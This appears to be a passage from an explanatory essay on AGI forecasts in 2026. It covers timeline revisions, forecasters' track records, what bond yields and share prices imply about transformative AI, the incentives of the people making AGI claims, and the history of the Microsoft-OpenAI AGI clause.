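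After *AI 2027* came out, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their own dates later and then earlier again. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030 at publication. The group's model gave December 2028, but he had added time for undiscovered mistakes in the model. By the end of 2025 his median for a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder, was in 2032, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these to the earlier dates of mid-2030 and mid-2028. METR's time horizons had been growing faster than the two had assumed, and Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, cut the horizon he thought necessary for automating coding from three years to one. By November both thought that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

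A forecaster who responds properly to evidence should sometimes move later and sometimes earlier, because anyone who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. Such revisions are therefore not proof that the forecasts are worthless, although critics often treat them that way. A greater worry is that the medians moved by a year and a half or more in a few months. Kokotajlo's change from three years to one was a judgement prompted by a single model, and another impressive or disappointing model could move his dates just as far.

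### Predictions that proved too slow

AI researchers moved their forecasts earlier between 2022 and 2023. 80,000 Hours notes that those surveyed by AI Impacts in 2022 did not expect AI to be able to write simple Python code until around 2027. In 2023 they said 2025, although AI could arguably do it already. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys. If they had fully accounted for the trend in 2022, the next year's progress should not have surprised them so much.

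Superforecasters did worse than experts on four AI benchmarks in a 2022 forecasting tournament, which also covered climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares some of the predictions with the results. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across that and the three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

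These forecasters overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Perhaps they treated AI like an ordinary technology, in which most promised breakthroughs arrive late.

Even after several years of rapid progress, forecasters were still underestimating AI in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the record for METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, already above the 3 hours that the public had expected by December. The median LEAP expert's forecast of 3.4 hours will probably prove too low as well, because the record needs to rise by only about 10 per cent to pass it and the models released since May are much better.

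Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In August and September 2025 LEAP's median expert gave only a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027. Some experts who doubted it thought this would need entirely new kinds of AI. LEAP quoted one expert as writing that the new results AI could get with known techniques "would be very easy for top working mathematicians". Several experts pointed out that AI could solve fewer than 10 per cent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A year later Astra solved 97.6 per cent of them, and by late November AI had solved two Millennium Prize Problems.

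An event with a 10 per cent chance sometimes happens, so the result alone doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated. But other forecasters made similar mistakes. Around November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 38 per cent chance on the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). The median answer to another Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered it, though, and it required the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

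The people who understood the problems best were no better at predicting this. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, thought we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of them. Anthropic, the company that succeeded, did not expect it so soon either. Its *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published about three months before the proof, called the Riemann hypothesis an "unreasonable challenge" after Claude's failed attempt at it.

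Some sceptics had predicted that progress as a whole would stall. Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* came out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. The title was badly wrong as a forecast of what models would be able to do, but the essay's argument has held up better. Marcus thought that neural networks would remain unreliable on their own and would have to be combined with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Models do still make things up, and Claude relied on such a system, Lean, to check its proof. Marcus also correctly predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, contrary to Musk's expectation.

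Forecasters also underestimated the AI business. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most of them were early in their careers and expected AGI soon.

| Measure | When surveyed | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 matches a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
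| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, overestimating one, underestimating two and getting the others almost exactly right. But revenue was nearly twice what they expected. An out-of-date starting figure explains only part of this, because revenue grew almost fivefold during the year. Customers spent more than even this enthusiastic group expected, which is some evidence against the common complaint that AI gets impressive as fast as optimists expect but useful only as fast as sceptics expect.

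### Why short-range accuracy says little about AGI

In Epoch AI's survey data, how accurate respondents were doesn't help in choosing whose dates for AGI to adopt. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

One reason is that people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland expects good benchmark results to lead fairly soon to AI that can do research. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how much real work AI can do. Suppose someone considers the two views equally likely, and that a particular FrontierMath score is 30 per cent likely if Lifland is right and 25 per cent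 likely if Erdil is. Seeing that score should raise their probability that Lifland is right only from 50 to 55 per cent (0.30 ÷ 0.55). To separate the two views, a forecast would have to be about something they disagree on, such as how much office work AI will do unsupervised in 2028.

The 2022 tournament produced a similar result for longer-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on 38 resolved questions with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The comparison covered risk rather than the date of AGI, but both depend on judgements that nobody has yet been able to test. Skill was also hard to identify, because individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

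The value of a short-range record also depends on what kind of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", which is progress through steady work and money, and "insight", which requires new ideas. Project managers can often predict grind. A forecaster with a good record on benchmarks therefore deserves some trust about AGI if only grind separates it from today's models, but that record is much less relevant if AI still needs a new idea, for example about how to learn over months on the job.

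Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis. They thought its age hinted that it probably wasn't about to be solved, and they were right in 2012. The same reasoning would have been wrong in October 2026, when the problem was 14 years older and a month from being solved.

A few forecasters will eventually be scored on AGI itself. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance, and experts a 9 per cent chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If he does, both groups will have been too cautious, but that will be only one result, and it will depend on what Bostrom means by AGI.

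## What financial markets imply

Investors can lose a lot of money if they are wrong about when AGI will arrive, while people who answer surveys about it lose nothing. Someone who lends money to the US government for 30 years at a fixed rate is betting, among other things, that the economy won't change radically before the loan is repaid. Bond prices also move as soon as enough investors change their minds, so a trader betting on what will happen in 2040 can make or lose money this year. But bond and share prices respond to many things besides AI, so economists need a theory to work out what those prices imply about it.

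### Why explosive growth should raise interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that investors who expected AI to cause either explosive growth or human extinction would push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and may want to borrow against their future income, while those who expect to be dead have no reason to save. In both cases people lend less and borrow more, which raises interest rates.

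The standard formula is

r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ is the return that people demand just for waiting, which includes compensation for the risk that they won't live to collect. The term θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent and θ is 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a real rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 10 per cent gives 11 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent, which Chow and his co-authors use as their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31 per cent.

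The risk of extinction raises ρ by about one percentage point for each 1 per cent of annual risk. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give the example of someone who thinks humanity has a 50 per cent chance of dying out within a year. She should be willing to borrow $10 and owe $20, because she sees only a 50 per cent chance that she will have to repay it.

The result depends a good deal on θ, which economists usually put between 0.5 and 5. Growth of 10 per cent could therefore imply a real interest rate from 6 to 51 per cent. Even 6 per cent is about twice the present rate.

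Some evidence supports the link with growth. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, high yields on inflation-linked bonds have tended to come before faster growth. But these bonds have existed for only a few decades, and none of the four economies grew at anything like 10 per cent a year in that time. The evidence on extinction is more indirect. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, for example, people saved more.

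### What present yields imply

The best measure of real interest rates is the yield on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. The ten-year yield was 2.91 per cent on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). With ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1, that yield implies growth of 1.9 per cent a year, which is ordinary for the United States. Halperin said that company leaders who talk of growth of 5 or 10 per cent or more are describing a world with real rates near 10 per cent (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026).

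The formula is too crude for anyone to take the 1.9 per cent literally. Chow and his co-authors built a fuller version, which predicted a real rate of 2.8 per cent even with no chance of transformative AI. The 30-year yield at the time was 1.6 per cent. They therefore rely on the predicted increase from AI rather than the predicted rate itself.

| Chance of transformative AI | Added to the 30-year real rate |
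|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The 30-year real yield rose from 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022 to 2.73 per cent in May 2026, according to *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026). If AI explained the whole rise, the increase would be consistent with roughly a one-in-five chance of transformative AI by 2043. That is much closer to the LEAP panel's forecast than to the AI Futures Project's, although both forecasts predict capability milestones rather than economic growth.

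AI probably doesn't explain the whole rise. The ten-year real yield was below −1 per cent in March 2022 and has since risen by about four percentage points. Halperin attributes some of that to the large cloud companies' spending on data centres. But more than half of the increase came before the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. Halperin and his co-authors thought at the time that inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes than AI.

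Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) examined why the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", they found that news about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise. News about AI explained none of it, because their estimates of the natural rate fell around AI model releases. They call the rise a puzzle.

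Yields rose again in late 2026. The ten-year real yield went from 2.63 per cent on 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, to 2.92 per cent on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Yields often move that much for other reasons, so METR's assessment may not have caused the rise. Yields were almost the same on 2 December as on 16 November, even though Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out in between.

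### Bond yields around model releases

A single rise in yields could have many causes, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked for a pattern across many model releases in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They tracked US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after.

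Chow and his co-authors' argument suggests that yields should rise when AI improves faster than investors expected. Instead they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 points adds about 2 per cent to the price of a 20-year bond that pays everything at the end, a large move for such a heavily traded market.

To test whether the fall was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured how yields moved around them. After correcting for having tested many maturities, they found about a 4 per cent probability that chance would produce a fall as large as the real one over the 15 days either side of a release. The probability rose to 13 per cent over the 30 days either side, so the evidence that the fall lasted six weeks is weaker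 than the evidence that yields fell at all.

The long windows are a weakness because they overlap heavily and include a lot of other news. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to more than twice the length of the whole period. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to separate overlapping releases and controlled for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news. Christensen and Rudebusch used windows of only three days around 26 releases and still found that the ten-year real yield fell, by about 0.04 percentage points per release. The direction of the effect therefore looks more certain than its size.

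The new models might simply have disappointed investors. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, answered the question in the title with "No". Halperin told Roytburg in September 2026 that the pattern "would suggest that the market on average has been disappointed".

The July version makes it hard to believe that disappointment caused the fall in yields. Andrews and Farboodi divided the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier or later at around the same time. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, while the change around the other 13 was too small to distinguish from chance. If disappointment were the cause, yields should have fallen more around the releases where the date moved later.

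The releases may have made investors less afraid of catastrophe, but a reduced fear of human extinction can't be the whole explanation. Andrews and Farboodi compared ordinary government bonds with TIPS of the same maturity. Both would be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone should leave their relative price the same, but it changed at longer maturities.

Other explanations depend on who would benefit from AI. The economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), built a model in which AGI raises growth from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this can happen if AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds then expect to be poorer, so they save more. A related theory is that AI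 makes the rich richer, and the rich save a larger share of what they get. Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download, perhaps because investors expected the gains from those models to be more widely shared.

Finally, faster growth would raise tax revenue, which could make US government debt safer and lower its yield. The economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron favour this explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. However, Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the cost of insuring US debt against default, which should have fallen if investors thought default had become less likely.

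Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but draw no conclusion about whether investors expect it to raise or lower growth. If Maresca is right, low yields are not evidence that investors doubt AGI. Chow and his co-authors had already considered inequality and thought it would only dampen the effect. They reasoned that the rich have the most influence on asset prices and would still want to spend some of their future wealth early. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the people who gain from AI also set the price of safe bonds.

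### Share prices after Huang's announcements

Nvidia's shares fell by 0.3 per cent after Huang said in March that AGI had been achieved. He said it again in September, about Astra, and the shares fell by 2 per cent on the next trading day. Roytburg reports that on the same day CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose by 15 per cent and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose by 2 per cent.

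Nvidia's small falls don't show whether investors believed Huang. Investors may not have believed him, the share price may already have reflected their belief in AGI, or they may have believed him but expected little effect on Nvidia's profits. A 2 per cent fall in a day is also fairly normal for a technology share.

CoreWeave's shares rose much more, but their rise can be explained without AGI. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, pointed out that Astra had put OpenAI ahead of its rivals for the first time in about a year, which helped the companies most dependent on OpenAI. He thought traders were selling Nvidia shares to buy CoreWeave. That is plausible, but he could have explained a rise in Nvidia's shares just as easily.

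The timing makes the reaction even harder to interpret. OpenAI had released Astra on the Thursday, and investors had all of Friday to trade on Brockman's claim about AGI. By the following Tuesday, Huang's post added an opinion but no new information about what the model could do. Andrews and Farboodi's larger sample is more useful. In it, the movements of Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 around model releases were mostly similar to those around random dates.

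Even a lasting change in share prices would be ambiguous, because faster growth can raise both dividends, which pushes prices up, and the return investors require, which pushes them down. In a simple model, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the gap between the required return and the growth rate of dividends. A share that will pay $5 next year, with a required return of 7 per cent and dividend growth of 2 per cent, is worth $100 (5 ÷ 0.05). Suppose AI raises real interest rates and the required return by three percentage points. If the company's dividends also grow three points faster, the price stays at $100. If they grow only one point faster, because competitors or customers get most of the benefit, the price falls to about $71 (5 ÷ 0.07).

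Halperin thinks that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave them like Uber and Lyft, which make money but are much less profitable than Google or Apple. Both AI companies were still private in September, so they had no public share price that could react. Fear of catastrophe would also push share prices down. Chow and his co-authors prefer interest rates as a measure because, in their theory, growth and fear of catastrophe both raise them.

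### Why investors could be wrong

Chow and his co-authors argue that if real interest rates were three percentage points too low, traders could make about $1 trillion from US government bonds alone, and that investors are unlikely to leave so much money unclaimed. To show how well markets gather information, they note that lithium producers' shares rose by 461 per cent after American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, although the use of lithium was secret. But some people knew about the lithium, whereas nobody knows when AI will transform the economy, and the people with the best evidence work at a few companies and own very little of the bond market.

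Investors could also be slow to learn. Specialists and superforecasters repeatedly underestimated AI between 2022 and 2026, and most bond traders follow it less closely. Halperin helped run a survey of groups ranging from the general public to AI researchers, and most expected AI to add only about half a percentage point to growth. Bond prices may reflect this common view more than the views of people who have studied the subject.

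Someone who thinks investors are wrong can bet against long-term bonds. Chow and his co-authors calculate that a fund of long-dated TIPS would lose about 60 per cent of its value if real rates rose by three percentage points, and a trader who had bet against it would gain that much. The trade can make money if other investors come to expect AGI, even if it doesn't arrive. Paul Christiano, who warned in November about an AI takeover, has written that he made such a bet.

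A trader who bets that AI will raise bond yields can be right and still lose money, because yields may fall first and force her to close her position. She never collects if AI kills everyone before other investors change their minds, and if AI makes everyone rich, she collects when extra money is worth least to her. The people most confident of upheaval may therefore bet too little to move prices, especially in such a large market. Private investors held about $17 trillion of bonds when Chow and his co-authors wrote.

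### What prices can rule out

Bond yields are a poor guide to small probabilities. Suppose the economy grows by 2 per cent a year for five years, after which AI either raises growth to 30 per cent for the next five or changes nothing. With ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1, the ten-year real yield should be:

| Chance of explosive growth after five years | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
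| 50% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 16.3% |

At a 50 per cent chance of explosive growth, the yield is below the midpoint between 3.0 and 16.3 because money is worth more to people if they stay poorer, so investors give that outcome more weight. A 10 per cent chance adds only 0.8 percentage points. Ten-year real yields rose by more than that in 2026, from a low of 1.72 per cent on 27 February (*10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*, 2026). So even if investors thought explosive growth was 10 per cent likely, nobody could tell from yields.

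On the standard theory, yields would reflect a 50 per cent chance of explosive growth within a decade much more clearly than a small one. A yield of 2.9 per cent is therefore good evidence that investors as a group don't think such growth is that likely. It is weaker evidence that they are right, and if Maresca's model is correct, the yield doesn't even establish what they think.

Yields are even less informative about AGI itself, because AGI might arrive without explosive growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to suppose that AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The economists forecast growth of only 3.5 per cent a year. Four years of growth at 2 per cent followed by six at 3.5 per cent would average 2.9 per cent, which by the formula implies a ten-year real yield of 3.9 per cent. That is one percentage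 point above the yield in early December, which was itself more than a point higher than in February.

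## What speakers stand to gain or lose

A bond trader who is wrong about AGI loses money, but most people who make public claims about AGI gain by being believed, and they can often do so long before anyone knows whether they were right. A chief executive who says that AGI is two years away, for example, may raise money on that forecast this month.

A speaker has an interest in a claim if they gain or lose money, standing or influence depending on whether others believe it. An interested speaker can still be honest. Someone who thinks AGI is close has a good reason to join an AI company or buy shares in one, so the belief may have come before the interest. To show dishonesty, a critic would need other evidence, such as a private message in which the speaker contradicts the public claim. It is also often unclear which claim would benefit a speaker, since the same statement may help them in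 one way and hurt them in another.

### Laboratory leaders

The companies that build the leading models need very large amounts of money. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It had also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can meet those commitments only if its sales grow enormously or investors make up the difference, and both are more likely if people expect AI to improve quickly.

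Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It was not about to run out of cash, but the $131 billion would cover only about 15 per cent of the commitments.

In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Buyers paid about $81 billion in the main offering, the largest on record, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before such a sale, says on its cover that some existing shareholders were also selling shares and would keep the proceeds. Those shareholders gained directly from a high price. The founders jointly control a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. They don't have to please investors to stay in charge, though they still need investors' money.

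OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. In June it announced that it had applied for this initial public offering (IPO), according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, which put the company's value at $852 billion. Less than three months later, Brockman welcomed the world to the AGI era. In the Stratechery interview he also called OpenAI "possibly the most scalable business ever".

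A leader who is raising money gains more clearly if people believe AGI is near than if they believe it is here. Investors who think it is near have a reason to fund the next data centre, but if they think it has arrived, they may ask why the company isn't making more money from it. Researchers may also prefer to join the company that seems closest to AGI, but those who want to be there when it is first built have less reason to join one that has already announced it.

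A company that warns about AI and supports modest rules may be sincere, or it may hope to head off stricter ones, and Anthropic's record on regulation fits either explanation. In July 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, calls far weaker.

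Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz were among the first funders of Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state laws on AI. People who want light regulation have a reason to describe AI as powerful but unthreatening, as Andreessen did when he said that AGI was here and people would keep their jobs. Stratechery's interviewer, who found the announcement of Astra very matter-of-fact and full of practical uses, asked Brockman whether calling AI a tool was marketing. Brockman replied that human judgement and control must last for ever, and that his team thinks hard about how to present its work. His answer could be sincere and still suit a company that sells software to cautious businesses.

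### Chipmakers, cloud companies and investors

Roytburg reported that when Huang announced in September that AGI had arrived, Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Huang clearly did, because Nvidia's sales depend heavily on companies that buy chips to build and run better AI. Nvidia had just announced quarterly revenue of $96 billion, 106 per cent more than a year earlier, and forecast $108 billion for the next quarter.

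Huang first wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on 300,000 of Nvidia's chips, a mistake that made Nvidia look better. Within days, he deleted the post and corrected the figure to 100,000. In the week before his announcement, the Nvidia director Mark Stevens had filed to sell up to $1 billion of his shares. Stevens would have gained from a higher share price, but his filing is not evidence that the two men coordinated or that Huang disbelieved what he wrote.

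Huang also has reasons to limit his claims. The US government restricts exports of advanced chips on security grounds, so Nvidia could lose sales if officials came to see AI as more dangerous. Nvidia's shareholders would also be alarmed if he said AI could build a company like Nvidia, and in March he put the chance of it doing so at zero.

Cloud companies have mixed interests too. CoreWeave's debts had worried investors for months before Astra came out, so the company badly needed people to believe that demand for computing would keep growing. Microsoft rents out computing power, but it also sells software that can use models from several companies. Stratechery's interviewer suggested that companies like Microsoft want models to become interchangeable, with the valuable part of the business built on top of them. Such a company gains if AI is very useful, but loses if customers think that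 one supplier has AGI and the others don't.

Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz have both invested in OpenAI, so they benefit when its valuation rises. They also invest in young companies that build products using AI models. In its January essay, Sequoia told founders, whose companies it hopes to invest in, that agents were ready for work. But a venture capital firm that is still buying shares would benefit if other investors recognized AGI a little later, because prices would stay lower in the meantime.

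In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He then started an investment fund of the same name, which gains if markets come to share his view. But unlike most forecasters, he has put money behind his forecast, so he loses if events prove it wrong.

### Consultancies, safety groups and forecasters

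Forrester sells research and advice to companies deciding what technology to buy. Clients need advice most when a technology seems important and confusing, and Forrester described AGI in a way that fits that need: it had arrived but was "just barely competent", with three further stages to prepare for. The firm also had its own 2025 forecast to defend. But AI that could do an expert's work might replace Forrester's own reports, which gives the firm a commercial reason to call AI unreliable.

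Safety groups depend largely on donations, and donors are more likely to give if they think the danger is close. A group that expected AGI in 2060 would find it harder to explain why it needed money now. Forecasts of fast progress also tend to get more attention than forecasts of slow progress. *AI 2027* made the AI Futures Project far better known, and the US vice president, JD Vance, said in 2025 that he had read it.

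The same groups lose credibility when they raise false alarms. The AI Futures Project drew criticism in 2025 when its members moved their forecasts to later dates, and another missed date would make its next warning easier to dismiss. Safety groups also have little reason to welcome claims that AGI has already arrived, because people who accept that Astra is AGI and see no disaster may conclude that the warnings about AGI were wrong.

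Some forecasters have given up money for their views, or expected to. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but it isn't evidence that his dates are right. Christiano, by contrast, stands to gain financially when other investors come to expect transformative AI, if he still holds his bet on rising interest rates.

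METR's position is different because it evaluates other organisations' claims. It took no payment for its work at Anthropic, but it needs companies to give it access, which could make it reluctant to publish anything too embarrassing. Its reputation also benefits when it finds something important. The need for access did not stop METR from publishing its disagreement with Anthropic's August risk report while the company was preparing to sell shares.

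The Forecasting Research Institute pays its panellists for their time and accuracy, whatever they predict, so their median date of 2050 is less likely to be swayed by money than most claims in this debate. Their careers can still give them a stake in the answer. An economist who has written for years that technology spreads slowly, for example, would find it awkward to forecast explosive growth.

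### Sceptics

Sceptics also have something to gain or lose. Gary Marcus has written books about the limits of current AI, including *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), and publishes a newsletter on the same subject. He has also argued for decades that AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit rules, so it would hurt his professional standing if neural networks alone reached AGI. He has much less at stake in his bet with Brundage, which would cost him $2,000 if he lost.

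AGI claims can be good for a sceptic's business, because each one gives readers a reason to look for a rebuttal. But the newsletter would lose its purpose if the claims became obviously true. Marcus has sometimes written against this interest, as when he called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis amazing on the day it came out.

Other sceptics lead rival projects. Yann LeCun left Meta and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which builds systems based on models of the physical world. He needs investors to believe that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence, just as OpenAI needs them to believe that its approach works. But he held this view long before he started the company, so the company can't be his original reason for holding it. Ben Goertzel, who told Musser that Astra lacked a creative spark, heads SingularityNET, which is developing its own approach to AGI.

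Ege Erdil thinks AGI is decades away, but his company, Mechanize, makes simulated work tasks that AI developers use to train their models. Mechanize benefits if developers believe that AI can eventually do all kinds of work but still has a great deal to learn. Its business would suffer if they believed that AGI had already arrived or was impossible.

Sceptics have far less money at stake than Anthropic or Nvidia, but some may depend on it more. A writer who earns most of her living from a sceptical newsletter may find it harder to change her mind than a billionaire who owns shares in five competing laboratories.

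### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, declaring AGI would have directly affected the finances of OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* reported that under their contract Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, based on one impressive model.

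OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on an unusual definition of AGI in 2023, which the news site The Information later uncovered. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* explains that AGI had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work, much as in OpenAI's Charter, and generate the maximum returns due to early investors, around $100 billion. The financial condition doesn't measure intelligence, but it made sense as protection for Microsoft, which would keep its rights until its investment had paid off.

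Accounts differ on whether the definition required OpenAI to have actually earned the profit. According to heise online, a model would count as AGI once it had generated $100 billion in profit. The software developer Willison, who quotes The Information's report in his history of the clause, takes the definition to mean that OpenAI's systems only had to be capable of generating that much. If the profit had to be earned first, OpenAI was years away from being able to declare AGI, because it was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029. If capability was enough, it could have argued that a new model could earn $100 billion but hadn't had time to do so.

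The Decoder also repeats a source's claim that Microsoft would have access to whatever OpenAI developed by 2030. If the source was right, Microsoft would have lost less from a declaration of AGI than heise online's account suggests. The contract was private, so outsiders had to rely on leaks.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He proposed much faster economic growth as the test instead. At the time, Microsoft stood to lose under its contract with OpenAI if OpenAI declared AGI, so a demanding test suited him. But many people with no stake in the contract have also argued that a company shouldn't grade its own models, and his interest doesn't weaken that argument.

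In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms of their agreement. OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI it made. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. But other terms still depended on the panel's decision. Windows Central reported that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, though it could spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

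| Term | Earlier contract, as reported | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | The announced terms don't mention AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to models | End at AGI | Last until 2032, even after AGI | Last until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Reports differ on what would end | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue until 2030, up to a cap |

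Under the October terms, each company could both gain and lose if OpenAI declared AGI. Suppose verification would have spared OpenAI a further $10 billion in payments to Microsoft. Microsoft would have lost that sum, but its stake of about 27 per cent in OpenAI would have risen in value by about $2.7 billion, ignoring tax, leaving a net loss of about $7.3 billion. If the news had also raised OpenAI's value by more than about $27 billion, Microsoft would have come out ahead (0.27 × 27 ≈ 7.3). OpenAI would have saved money, but it risked a public defeat if the panel disagreed and a quarrel with a company that supplied much of its computing power.

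OpenAI and Microsoft ended the arrangement on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a limit on the total. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. The announcement doesn't use the term AGI, but The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone. In September Stratechery's interviewer told Brockman that the definition was "finally, I think, out of your Microsoft agreement", and Brockman did not correct him. The main payments no longer depend on AGI, though a minor provision about it could have survived in the full contract, which is still private.

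Brockman's claim in September can't have been an attempt to escape those payments, because they had stopped depending on AGI more than four months earlier. In early April, when a declaration would still have gone to an expert panel, he had said only that he was "70 to 80%" of the way there. The dates are consistent with two explanations. He may have spoken more freely once declaring AGI had no contractual effect, or Astra may have impressed him more than the earlier models had.

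### When investors can sue over a claim

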